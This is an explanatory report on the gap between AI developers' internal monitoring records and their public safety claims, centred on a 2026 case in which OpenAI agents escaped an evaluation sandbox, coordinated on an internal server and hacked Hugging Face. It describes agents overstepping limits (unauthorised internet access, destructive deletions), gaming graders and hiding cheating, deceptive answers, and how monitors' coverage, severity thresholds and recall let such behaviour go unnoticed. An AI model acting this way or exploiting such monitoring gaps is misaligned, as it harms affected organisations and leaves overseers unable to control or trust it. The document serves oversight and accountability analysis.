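# When an AI developer's own monitoring data contradicts its public safety statements

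## What developers record about their models and what they tell the public

Companies that build large AI models keep detailed records of what those models do once people start using them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both run automated checks over conversations and have staff review the worrying ones. The resulting records, called telemetry, include logs, automated flags, reviewers' tickets, incident reports and usage statistics. These companies also often talk about safety to customers, journalists, investors and governments. A safety statement is any public claim by a developer about how its models behave or how it controls them, whether in an advertisement or in sworn testimony.

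A developer might tell customers that its model refuses a certain kind of request while its logs contain thousands of conversations in which the model complied. Somebody may have lied, but it may also be that whoever wrote the statement never saw the logs, or that the model has changed since the statement came out.

Much of this evidence comes from production monitoring, which means checking a model's behaviour in real use rather than testing it before release. Tests before release miss things. In 2026 several Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security exercises, and Anthropic wrote afterwards that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". (Misalignment is the field's word for a model acting in ways its developer did not intend.)

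### The path of a flagged conversation

Suppose a ChatGPT user spends several evenings writing about a former colleague, at first venting anger and then asking where the colleague parks. The first record of this is the chat log, which the service stores so that the user can return to it.

Software reads the conversation next. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists among the tools. A classifier is a model trained to sort text into categories such as "threat" and "no threat". It typically produces a score, and the system flags text that scores above a threshold set by the developer. A reasoning model can do the same job more slowly by working through the conversation and comparing it with a written policy. Hash-matching compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with fingerprints of known illegal images,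 and a blocklist is a list of forbidden items.

A flag often carries a category and a severity level so that staff can review the most severe cases first. A trained reviewer then looks at the exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems can pick up a signal without capturing what the person meant. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or send the case for closer investigation, where staff assess the risk using what OpenAI calls structured criteria.

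If a user has broken a serious rule, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately and ban their other accounts. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) also lists milder measures, such as warnings and limits on sharing content. If a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police. It calls its criteria for notifying them flexible, because a user planning violence may never state the target, means and timing. The decision therefore relies heavily on judgement, and it is the step that matters most if a flagged user goes on to hurt someone. A banned user can appeal to have the decision reviewed again.

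By the end of a review, the company will normally have records of the conversation, the flag, the reviewer's assessment, the decision and any appeal. In chronological order, these records show what the software detected, when a person first looked and what that person decided.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that run during conversations. If one detects a likely attempt to write malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. To study traffic in bulk, Anthropic groups conversations by topic. It also summarises individual exchanges and analyses the summaries, which can expose an account whose messages look harmless one at a time.

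Developers publish some of these records as totals. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals in that period, and the company overturned 42,000 bans. It also sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child-abuse material, of which 12,614 came from hash-matching. These figures show how much a developer's systems catch and how often it overturns bans on appeal, but not how much the systems miss.

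### Watching the company's own agents

Developers also use their models internally, increasingly as agents that carry out long tasks on their own, running code and using other tools. METR, an independent evaluation group, assessed the risks of this use in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part.

With customers, a developer mostly worries about what a person is trying to do with the model, but with these internal agents it worries about the model itself, which may have access to the developer's own code and even to the safeguards meant to contain it. The records of internal use are also more detailed. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI's internal monitor receives the whole session, including the agent's written reasoning, the tools it called and what those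 tools returned. The monitor reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, assigns a category and a severity level, and alerts the teams that investigate.

A monitor that reads sessions afterwards produces evidence but doesn't prevent anything. OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved towards intervention. Fortune (2026) reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the company introduced tools that alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and pause the activity if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic said it had built something similar.

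Among AI developers, Anthropic has published the most detail on how it handles internal flags. In its April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes using Claude models to monitor a portion of the work its agents do for staff. A second stage filters out common false alarms and summarises the rest. Researchers then read about 50 transcripts a week by hand. They post anything strange on the company's internal Slack, and staff decide how much effort to put into investigating it.

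Such a system can be judged by its coverage and its recall. Coverage is the share of a model's activity that the monitor examines, and recall is the share of bad events, among those examined, that it detects. A developer can do well on one and badly on the other. The blog rud.is (2026) reproduced coverage figures from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. One monitor examined 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. Because an agent's session contains many actions, roughly half of the text from these coding agents still passed through that monitor at some point.

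### Records without readers

Much of this telemetry goes unread, so the company doesn't know everything it contains. Anthropic's April update gives a small example. Mythos Preview had twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first-stage monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher. Anthropic says this was likely because the second stage concentrated on more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

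When Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July 2026, it found incidents in security exercises dating back to April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that its monitoring had largely not covered evaluations, the tests it runs on models. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid automated flags as false positives during model training, so flawed training tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

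A developer's monitoring can also fail to record flags at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on Anthropic's disclosure that about 50,000 contractors had used its models with certain safeguards disabled. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flags. The raw transcripts survived, and Anthropic later ran a model over them, but until then nobody had a list of suspicious exchanges to check.

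So a company can have evidence that contradicts its public claims without any employee being aware of it. The law may or may not still treat the company as knowing about the evidence.

### What developers say, and to whom

Safety statements differ in how carefully people write them and in who acts on them. Developers seldom document who drafts each one, so the middle column below mostly reflects ordinary corporate practice.

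| Kind of statement | Who usually writes it | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and public-affairs material | Communications and policy staff | Customers, parents, journalists |
| Blog posts about safety | Safety teams together with communications staff | Users, journalists, researchers |
| System card | The teams that tested the model | Business customers, researchers, regulators |
| Safety framework | Safety and policy staff, with executives' approval | Governments, investors, employees |
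| Risk report | Internal experts on each risk, with executives' approval | Outside researchers, the board, legislators |
| Testimony and letters to legislators | Executives, policy staff and lawyers | Legislators and their staff |
| Securities filings | Finance staff and lawyers, with executives' signatures | Investors |
| Reports required by law | Legal and compliance staff, using data from enforcement teams | Regulators |

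Public-affairs material tends to be short and general. In a leaflet on user safety, OpenAI (2025) says it combines automated systems with human review "to identify and block harmful material". The leaflet includes no success rate, and readers could not easily tell what figure in the logs would disprove the claim.

A system card is the detailed document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. It can run to hundreds of pages. Anthropic describes the contents of the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, as "pre-deployment evaluations". Developers collect most of their telemetry about a model only after its card is out. They sometimes revise a card after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview opens with a list of corrections made a day after publication, including the removal of a quotation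 that had come from a different model.

A developer's safety framework sets out in advance which model abilities would be dangerous and what the developer will do when a model has them. Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, also governs its risk reports. These reports cover models used only inside the company as well as those on sale, and Anthropic promises one every three to six months. Unusually, the policy commits the company either to keep its practice in line with a risk report's descriptions of safeguards or to track and report noteworthy departures from them. Later monitoring data can therefore contradict what a report says about monitoring.

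Anthropic's August 2026 report raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The blogger thezvi read all 186 pages and was moderately reassured, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it" (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Outside readers have to make some such assumption because they see only what the company selects from its records.

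Legislators are in the same position, though they can ask questions. After the security incidents, Anthropic answered written questions from the office of US Representative Casar. The office replied that it saw nothing in the answers to indicate that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents, and pointed out that the transcript review began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic has acknowledged that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its investigation.

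Some public statements are legally required, such as the reports on content moderation and complaints that Anthropic publishes for parts of Claude.ai under the EU's Digital Services Act. Others are voluntary but draw directly on telemetry, such as Anthropic's (2026) threat report, which describes cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026.

### Why the readers of the records are rarely the authors

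Privacy partly explains why developers' monitoring data is kept separate from their public statements. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information and confines their work to secure systems. As a result, a colleague drafting a web page about safety presumably cannot check its claims against users' conversations.

The volume of monitoring data also contributes to the gap between internal records and public statements. In Anthropic's internal pipeline, the second stage of the monitor that reads both prompts and answers discards 95% of the flags it receives, and summaries replace most of the rest. Several people and programs, each using different criteria for what is important, shorten the information before it reaches anyone who writes for the public. The person drafting a press statement also wants a clear sentence, which a reviewer who has spent the week on exceptions would probably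 want to qualify.

The gap between internal records and public statements is smallest for risk reports. Under Anthropic's policy, internal subject-matter experts assess the risks and write the draft, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, give final approval. They then send the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic may remove material from the public version for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, but it commits to disclosing that it has made each cut.

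### How outsiders get to see the records

Outsiders normally see telemetry only when the developer chooses to show it. The main exception is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and data. Discovery is of little use if the data is gone, so a company that faces or expects a lawsuit or investigation issues a legal hold, an instruction to staff to keep records that may be relevant.

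Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. A lawyer's memo about a batch of flagged conversations may qualify, but sending the conversations themselves to a lawyer does not make them privileged.

Information can also come from employees. Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to punish workers for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing, but their reach depends on the place, the subject and who receives the report. Companies can add their own rules. Anthropic has an internal policy against retaliation for reporting breaches of its safety framework, and in February 2026 it widened the reporting channels and gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach (Anthropic, 2026).

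## How to tell whether a record contradicts a statement

A log entry and a public claim conflict only if they are about the same thing. An investigator must first check that both concern the same model and the same period, and that the company used words like "harmful" in the same sense in each. This check resolves many apparent contradictions. The rest fall into four kinds, all of which can occur even at an honest company.

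### Four kinds of contradiction

A statement can already be false when the company makes it. In spring 2026 an OpenAI team registered predictions about GPT-5.4, then a new ChatGPT model, together with measured error rates for an earlier model, GPT-5.2. The team reported that GPT-5.2 asserted things its own reasoning treated as untrue at a rate of 74 per 100,000 responses, but the team's data showed 267.7. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, corrects this copying error and acknowledges that it made their forecasting method look better than it was.

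A statement can also be a fair reading of the evidence at first and turn out false when more data arrives. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the company's harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because other safeguards would catch some violations, but Williams and colleagues later measured about 63 per 100,000. They had also predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while behaving as if it had run a search, 1.7 times per 100,000 responses. It did so 35.2 times. Rates also drift while a model is in use, so a figure that was right in launch week may be wrong two months later. In the typical category, the team found more variation within one model's time on the market than between successive models, though changes to the models' standing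 instructions may explain some of it.

A literally true statement can mislead because of what it leaves out. In September 2026, the week it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a graph showing that the model scored 0.0% on a cheating test. The test consisted of very hard hacking exercises with a forbidden shortcut planted in the surrounding infrastructure, and Astra never tried to exploit it. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. According to the newsletter Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, did not find such sudden drops to near zero encouraging. The worry, as Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught a model to game the tests.

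OpenAI says it built no training exercises to target this test. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it also reports that Astra tried to get around warnings in 19% of runs in one test, and concedes that a zero on the cheating test "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary in real-world settings". It expanded its discussion of such limits six days after publishing the card. Someone who saw only the graph would have learned none of this, and would have more reason to complain than someone who read the whole card.

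A company can also make a claim without adequate data to support it. OpenAI detects deception largely by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. OpenAI noted in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 that models without this reasoning may have similar problems with deception but are much harder to study. If OpenAI advertised such a model as honest, the claim might well be true, but the company could not show that from its logs.

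Many claims are too vague to fall into any of these groups. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove.

### Who knew about the conflict

An executive who reads an incident report and then approves a press release denying the incident has deceived the public. If the incident was recorded in a log that nobody opened, the press release is just as false, but the company's failure was in not looking. Many cases fall in between, such as when a reviewer closed the ticket too soon or a manager saw only a summary. These cases differ in who knew about the incident, and how much they knew, when the company released the statement. The legal tests for deception don't all depend on these facts in the same way.

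If OpenAI's internal coding agents misbehaved seriously in a new way, the company's monitor would often flag it at a level that people were unlikely to review. The monitor rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that people mainly reviewed levels 3 and 4. To imitate misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated, researchers removed the description of one category at a time from the monitor's instructions. Of the cases it would normally have rated 3, the monitor still rated 95% at level 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half at level 3. OpenAI said it was developing further stages to bring unusual low-rated cases to reviewers.

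### What "we detected no serious incidents" supports

Suppose a developer has monitored N sessions and found no serious incidents. How common could such incidents still be?

Let p be the chance that a session contains a serious incident, c the monitor's coverage and r its recall. A detection requires that an incident happens, that the monitor examines the session and that it recognises the incident, so each session produces a detection with probability p × c × r. The chance of no detections in N sessions is (1 − pcr)^N, which for rare incidents is very close to e^(−Npcr). At 95% confidence, the highest rate that a clean record cannot rule out is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, this happens when Npcr is about 3, which gives:

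p ≈ 3 / (N × c × r)

With 10 million sessions, 20% coverage and 50% recall, the upper limit is 3 incidents per million sessions, or 30 in total. The table shows how this limit changes.

| Coverage | Recall | Highest compatible rate, per million sessions | Incidents in 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.3 | 3 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.6 | 6 |
| 20% | 50% | 3 | 30 |
| 20% | 10% | 15 | 150 |
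| 0.2% | 50% | 300 | 3,000 |

The last row uses the coverage that Anthropic reported for one part of its internal traffic, but the recall is invented. In the top row the monitor is perfect, so if it finds nothing, nothing happened in those sessions. The 3 is the number of incidents that the underlying rate could still produce, on average, in another 10 million sessions.

The formula assumes incidents are independent, but often they aren't. One badly configured task can cause the same failure in a hundred sessions. If the monitor samples sessions at random and has a one-in-ten chance of catching each failure, it will almost certainly catch at least one of the hundred. But if it doesn't cover that kind of task, or can't detect that kind of failure, it will miss them all. The 30 incidents could then be 30 bursts of a hundred sessions each, for a total of 3,000 sessions.

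The formula also assumes that the sessions examined resemble the rest. Williams and colleagues studied ChatGPT conversations but left out business accounts, employees, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They say their rates mainly describe the remaining conversations. Finding no incidents in that sample would not show how many had occurred among business customers. The formula can also overstate the number of missed incidents, because a developer that picks out its riskiest sessions may catch most incidents while examining only a small share of sessions.

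Recall is the hardest input to estimate. OpenAI measured recall of 97.6% on 21 real transcripts that its staff had labelled level 3, but 69% on 63 borderline ones. Staff can label only incidents that somebody has found, so tests like this probably overstate recall for well-hidden ones. A model might also deliberately hide its worst behaviour. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers instructed it to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

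A developer can state a null result in a way that lets readers check it. Williams and colleagues predicted that no new type of misbehaviour would appear in 0.003% or more of GPT-5.4's ChatGPT responses, and their audit of about 700,000 conversations found none. They assumed that the audit would catch any type that appeared at least ten times. A type at the 0.003% threshold would appear about 20 times on average and fewer than ten times in only 0.5% of samples, so allowing for up to ten such types, the total chance of a miss is 5%. The assumption about what the audit would catch is the weak point. The evidence for it is that the method, applied retrospectively, would have caught one fairly common misbehaviour, the calculator trick. The team also warns that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

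"Serious" needs a definition as well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that only synthetic tests had ever triggered level 4 of the company's monitor. But OpenAI reserves that level for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Deleting cloud data without approval and disabling monitoring systems are level 3, and GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than its predecessor, though still rarely. In one internal case, a user gave the model permission to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking, and may have wiped out unsaved work. A company could truthfully report no top-level incidents while its model was taking actions like these.

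### Published rates of deception in real traffic

For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI ran a monitor over a large set of conversations representative of real use to find answers that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. It flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3, an older model, and about 2.1% from a near-final version of GPT-5's reasoning model. These figures support a claim that GPT-5 deceives users less than o3. They would contradict a claim that GPT-5 doesn't deceive users, but OpenAI didn't claim that, and it called the remaining deception concerning.

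The 2.1% is the share of responses the monitor flagged, and some flags are false alarms. OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, at 81%, and its recall, the share of real cases it catches, at 84%. If both held in real traffic, about 1.7% of responses would be correctly flagged, and adding the missed cases would bring the true rate to about 2%. But OpenAI measured both on an internal dataset, and precision falls when what a monitor looks for is rarer. If the monitor wrongly flagged even 2% of honest responses, nearly all the flags would be false alarms, and the true rate would be close to 0.1%.

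OpenAI has since published newer figures. The GPT-5.2 system card gives overall rates, while Williams and colleagues list rates for eight kinds of deceptive behaviour separately. Adding those eight rates gives a maximum for the overall rate, since one response can fall into two categories.

| Model | Responses judged deceptive | Traffic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 4.8% | Sample representative of real use | OpenAI |
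| GPT-5 (near-final) | 2.1% | Sample representative of real use | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.7% | Trials with users before GPT-5.2's release | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.6% | Trials with users before its release | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.2 | At most 0.95% | ChatGPT, December 2025 to January 2026 | Williams and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | At most 1.13% | ChatGPT, March 2026 | Williams and colleagues |

GPT-5.2 appears twice, with rates that differ by a factor of at least 1.7. The two teams likely looked at different traffic and defined their categories differently, but someone who found one rate in an internal file and the other on a website might suspect a cover-up.

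Totals like these combine trivial and serious behaviour. GPT-5 did worse than o3 in only one category, failing to cite sources when instructed to, often because there were no relevant sources to cite. A category can also change a lot while the total barely moves. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the maximum rose only slightly, but false statements about what the model's tools had done or returned tripled, from 65 to 207 per 100,000 responses. The largest category for GPT-5.4 was fabricated facts, and OpenAI has since said that its automated judge for that category is less precise than its judges for the others.

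Laboratory test results can contradict production data. OpenAI reported that deception in real traffic fell by almost four-fifths from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. In the same table, it reported that the rate rose from 34.3% to 88.8% on a test that asked about missing images and demanded a strict answer format, such as a single number. A press release could have accurately quoted either result alone, but OpenAI published both and explained that the model had put following the format ahead of admitting that it had no image.

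### When the definition changes

Developers often revise how they measure a behaviour, which can change the published score even if the behaviour stays the same. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for avoiding hateful content on a set of difficult prompts and 0.822 for avoiding harassment. By July, OpenAI had merged the two categories, and the same model scored a perfect 1.000. OpenAI had already found that requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow, were lowering the hate score, so part of the earlier shortfall did not reflect violations. OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores across system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

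Changes to a measuring system can make an old claim impossible to check. In April, OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.5 would misbehave in ChatGPT. By July it had the real traffic, but it had changed its measuring system so much that it judged a fair comparison with the forecasts infeasible. It said it would prioritize such comparisons in future cards.

Figures can also change within hours. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. About ten minutes before the company announced the post on social media, the page listed the model's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) as 4.2%. Roughly two hours later, the listed rate was 2%. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol also dropped, from 12.2% to 9.4%, so Astra's advantage over it grew from about threefold to nearly fivefold. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate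 of the available model's performance. An investigator would need the settings and raw results behind both versions to determine whether the 4.2% was a mistake or a valid but less favorable measurement.

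## OpenAI's account of its agent monitoring and the incidents of 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures on the monitor that reads its internal coding agents' sessions. Four months later, hundreds of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and OpenAI didn't realise its agents were responsible until a week after the intrusion ended. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that the company misled the public about how closely it watched its experiments. OpenAI has published a detailed account of what its alarms detected and when, so outsiders can compare much of what the company said with what it had recorded.

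### The March figures

An OpenAI researcher wrote on the forum LessWrong, in *How we monitor internal coding agents*, that the company now monitors "99.9% of internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment". The rest came mainly from "bespoke or local setups", which OpenAI said it was working to cover. The monitor had caught agents trying to upload files to the public internet and to manipulate their users with planted instructions. It had not caught any real case of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task).

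SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the system had examined tens of millions of coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing for failures, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. OpenAI also said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. A commenter on LessWrong called this a low bar and asked how the monitor performed against attacks designed to evade it. The researcher replied that such testing was now a high priority.

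These figures are fairly strong evidence about coding sessions. Suppose "tens of millions" means 20 million and the monitor would recognise half of all top-level incidents. A clean record then rules out a rate above 0.3 per million sessions, or about six incidents in total, by the formula in the previous section. But the figures are not evidence about other kinds of session. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring of agents' reasoning had historically focused on internal coding "rather than research workloads". Research workloads include training runs and evaluations, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in evaluations.

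The March post stated its scope accurately, but a reader could easily miss what it left out. One commenter asked why OpenAI wasn't monitoring the last 0.1%. A more useful question would have been how much of the company's agent activity counted as coding traffic.

### Warnings in May, June and early July

OpenAI described the events in a technical report on 26 August 2026. The incident centred on ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI runs it with some safeguards switched off to measure the model's full capabilities. The evaluation runs in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the agents away from the internet and the company's other systems.

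In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software packages. In an early note, an agent asked for a file it needed to finish a task. By 26 May, some agents had also used the server to reach the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the notes and instances of unauthorized internet access. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was or whom the team told.

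On 26 June, agents running ExploitGym gained administrator access to the server. The next day, a security tool alerted staff to unusual scanning of the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the evaluation.

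The agents carried on, and late on 4 July their activity knocked the server offline. Responders investigated on 5 July and found that the agents had taken administrator-level control. The responders shut the server down, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt version online with tighter restrictions. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes the server's software, about the flaw. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and within a day agents had reached the internet again.

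According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board, or how much the communication between agents mattered, when the company restarted its evaluations. Its on-call responders had identified the message board ten days earlier, on 27 June. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

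OpenAI did not examine other evidence in its training records until after the attack. Its researchers then reviewed the reasoning and actions in millions of sessions from past training and evaluation runs. They found that the model mainly responsible for the attack had probed its surroundings increasingly often during part of its training. Its more serious unauthorised communication with other agents had also increased sharply. The models had sometimes tried to hide their cheating from automated graders, and had written about this very openly in their reasoning.

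This review doesn't prove that a monitor would have caught the problem in the spring, because OpenAI says it had improved its ability to detect these behaviours "with the benefit of hindsight". The same caution applies to its claim that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But the claim implies that the relevant monitoring was not running on these evaluations in July.

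### The break-in and who told whom

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the worker machines behind Hugging Face's dataset service. They took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards also took part. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

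OpenAI's report doesn't mention any alert from its own systems during those three days. The dates of the later exchanges also come from that report, except for the date of the August conference talk, which comes from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What people told one another |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident on its blog. |
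| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacted Hugging Face to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A security tool alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in the research systems. They traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert. |
| 20 July | OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and warned Hugging Face. It replied that it had already replaced two of them and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. |
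| 21 July | OpenAI told the public. |
| 5 August | OpenAI described the agents' message board at Black Hat, a security conference. |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, including its account of the earlier warnings. |

On 17 July, OpenAI was asking whether it might be a victim of an attack that its own agents had carried out. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights the exchange of 20 July, when OpenAI discovered its role by asking Hugging Face to revoke credentials and hearing that it already had. Reuters reported that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted, according to *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (Insurance Journal, 2026).

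Once OpenAI had made the connection, it informed Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. It took longer to respond seriously to the first warnings. Almost eight weeks passed between the internal team's observation in late May and the shutdown of ExploitGym.

### Later findings about the attack and other targets

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published an independent analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

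Fortune reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to review only events from 7 to 13 July. That window covers the attack but excludes the sighting in late May, the decision on 27 June not to stop, the server compromise that staff found on 5 July and the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The reviewers could say a good deal about the agents but had no mandate to examine how OpenAI's staff had handled the warnings.

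OpenAI also added to its public account over the summer. According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company added that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. It later said that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was not involved, and that incidents at the UK's AI Security Institute and at Irregular, a security company, were separate. Dubach argues that such changes are a failure of public reporting only if the company makes them silently, and that a dated correction preserves what it knew and when.

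More targets became public in September. Four advocacy groups that are suing OpenAI and four other developers list some of them in their complaint. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. It cites New York Times and BBC articles of 23 September, which attribute these incidents to OpenAI's agents.

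### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November under state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, penalize each of the two defendants $2,500 per violation, and make the company return any money or profits it gained improperly.

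In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for facts that a party believes but cannot yet prove at first hand. It calls several of OpenAI's assurances misleading:

- OpenAI ran its experimental testing under strict control and with constant oversight.
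- It monitored its models robustly.
- It tested them in sandboxes strong enough to stop them breaking out and causing damage in the real world.

The state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and continued its experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

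The case also concerns incidents beyond Hugging Face. The state says OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint contrasts this with the 27 such incidents OpenAI had disclosed publicly.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

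OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement to CNBC, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company pointed to its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its new safeguards. It said the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

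### Comparing the statements with the records

OpenAI's March statement holds up when read literally. It concerned coding traffic, and the earliest relevant event in OpenAI's chronology, an agent writing a file to the internal server, dates from 20 April. The fair criticism is that the statement left too much out, because anyone who read "99.9%" as a measure of how closely OpenAI monitored its agents in general would have been badly wrong. How much OpenAI is to blame for that misreading is debatable, since the same sentence included the words "internal coding".

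The most reassuring part of OpenAI's March announcement was that there had been no alerts at the highest level. Wider monitoring coverage might not have changed that. OpenAI reserves the highest level for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and by its account the agents that broke into Hugging Face were only trying to solve their test, so a monitor might have rated even that break-in lower. OpenAI has since made violations of a critical security boundary trigger its most urgent alerts, whatever the agent's motive.

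The assurances about secure testing are harder to defend, and how much harder depends largely on when OpenAI gave them. OpenAI may have had some reason to believe an assurance it gave before May, even if later events made it outdated. It may also have lacked the evidence to give one, if nobody had tested the sandbox against models this capable. From late May, the company's internal records contradicted any claim that the sandbox kept agents off the internet. From 27 June, responders knew that agents were using the server to move through the network, and by 5 July they knew that agents had taken it over.

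If OpenAI repeated an assurance after those dates, it would have been false at the time. Whoever wrote it may not have known, since OpenAI says that even the leaders of its incident response had an incomplete picture. The August report still has a heading stating that evaluations like ExploitGym "were conducted in a secure environment", although the pages that follow describe how agents got out of that environment.

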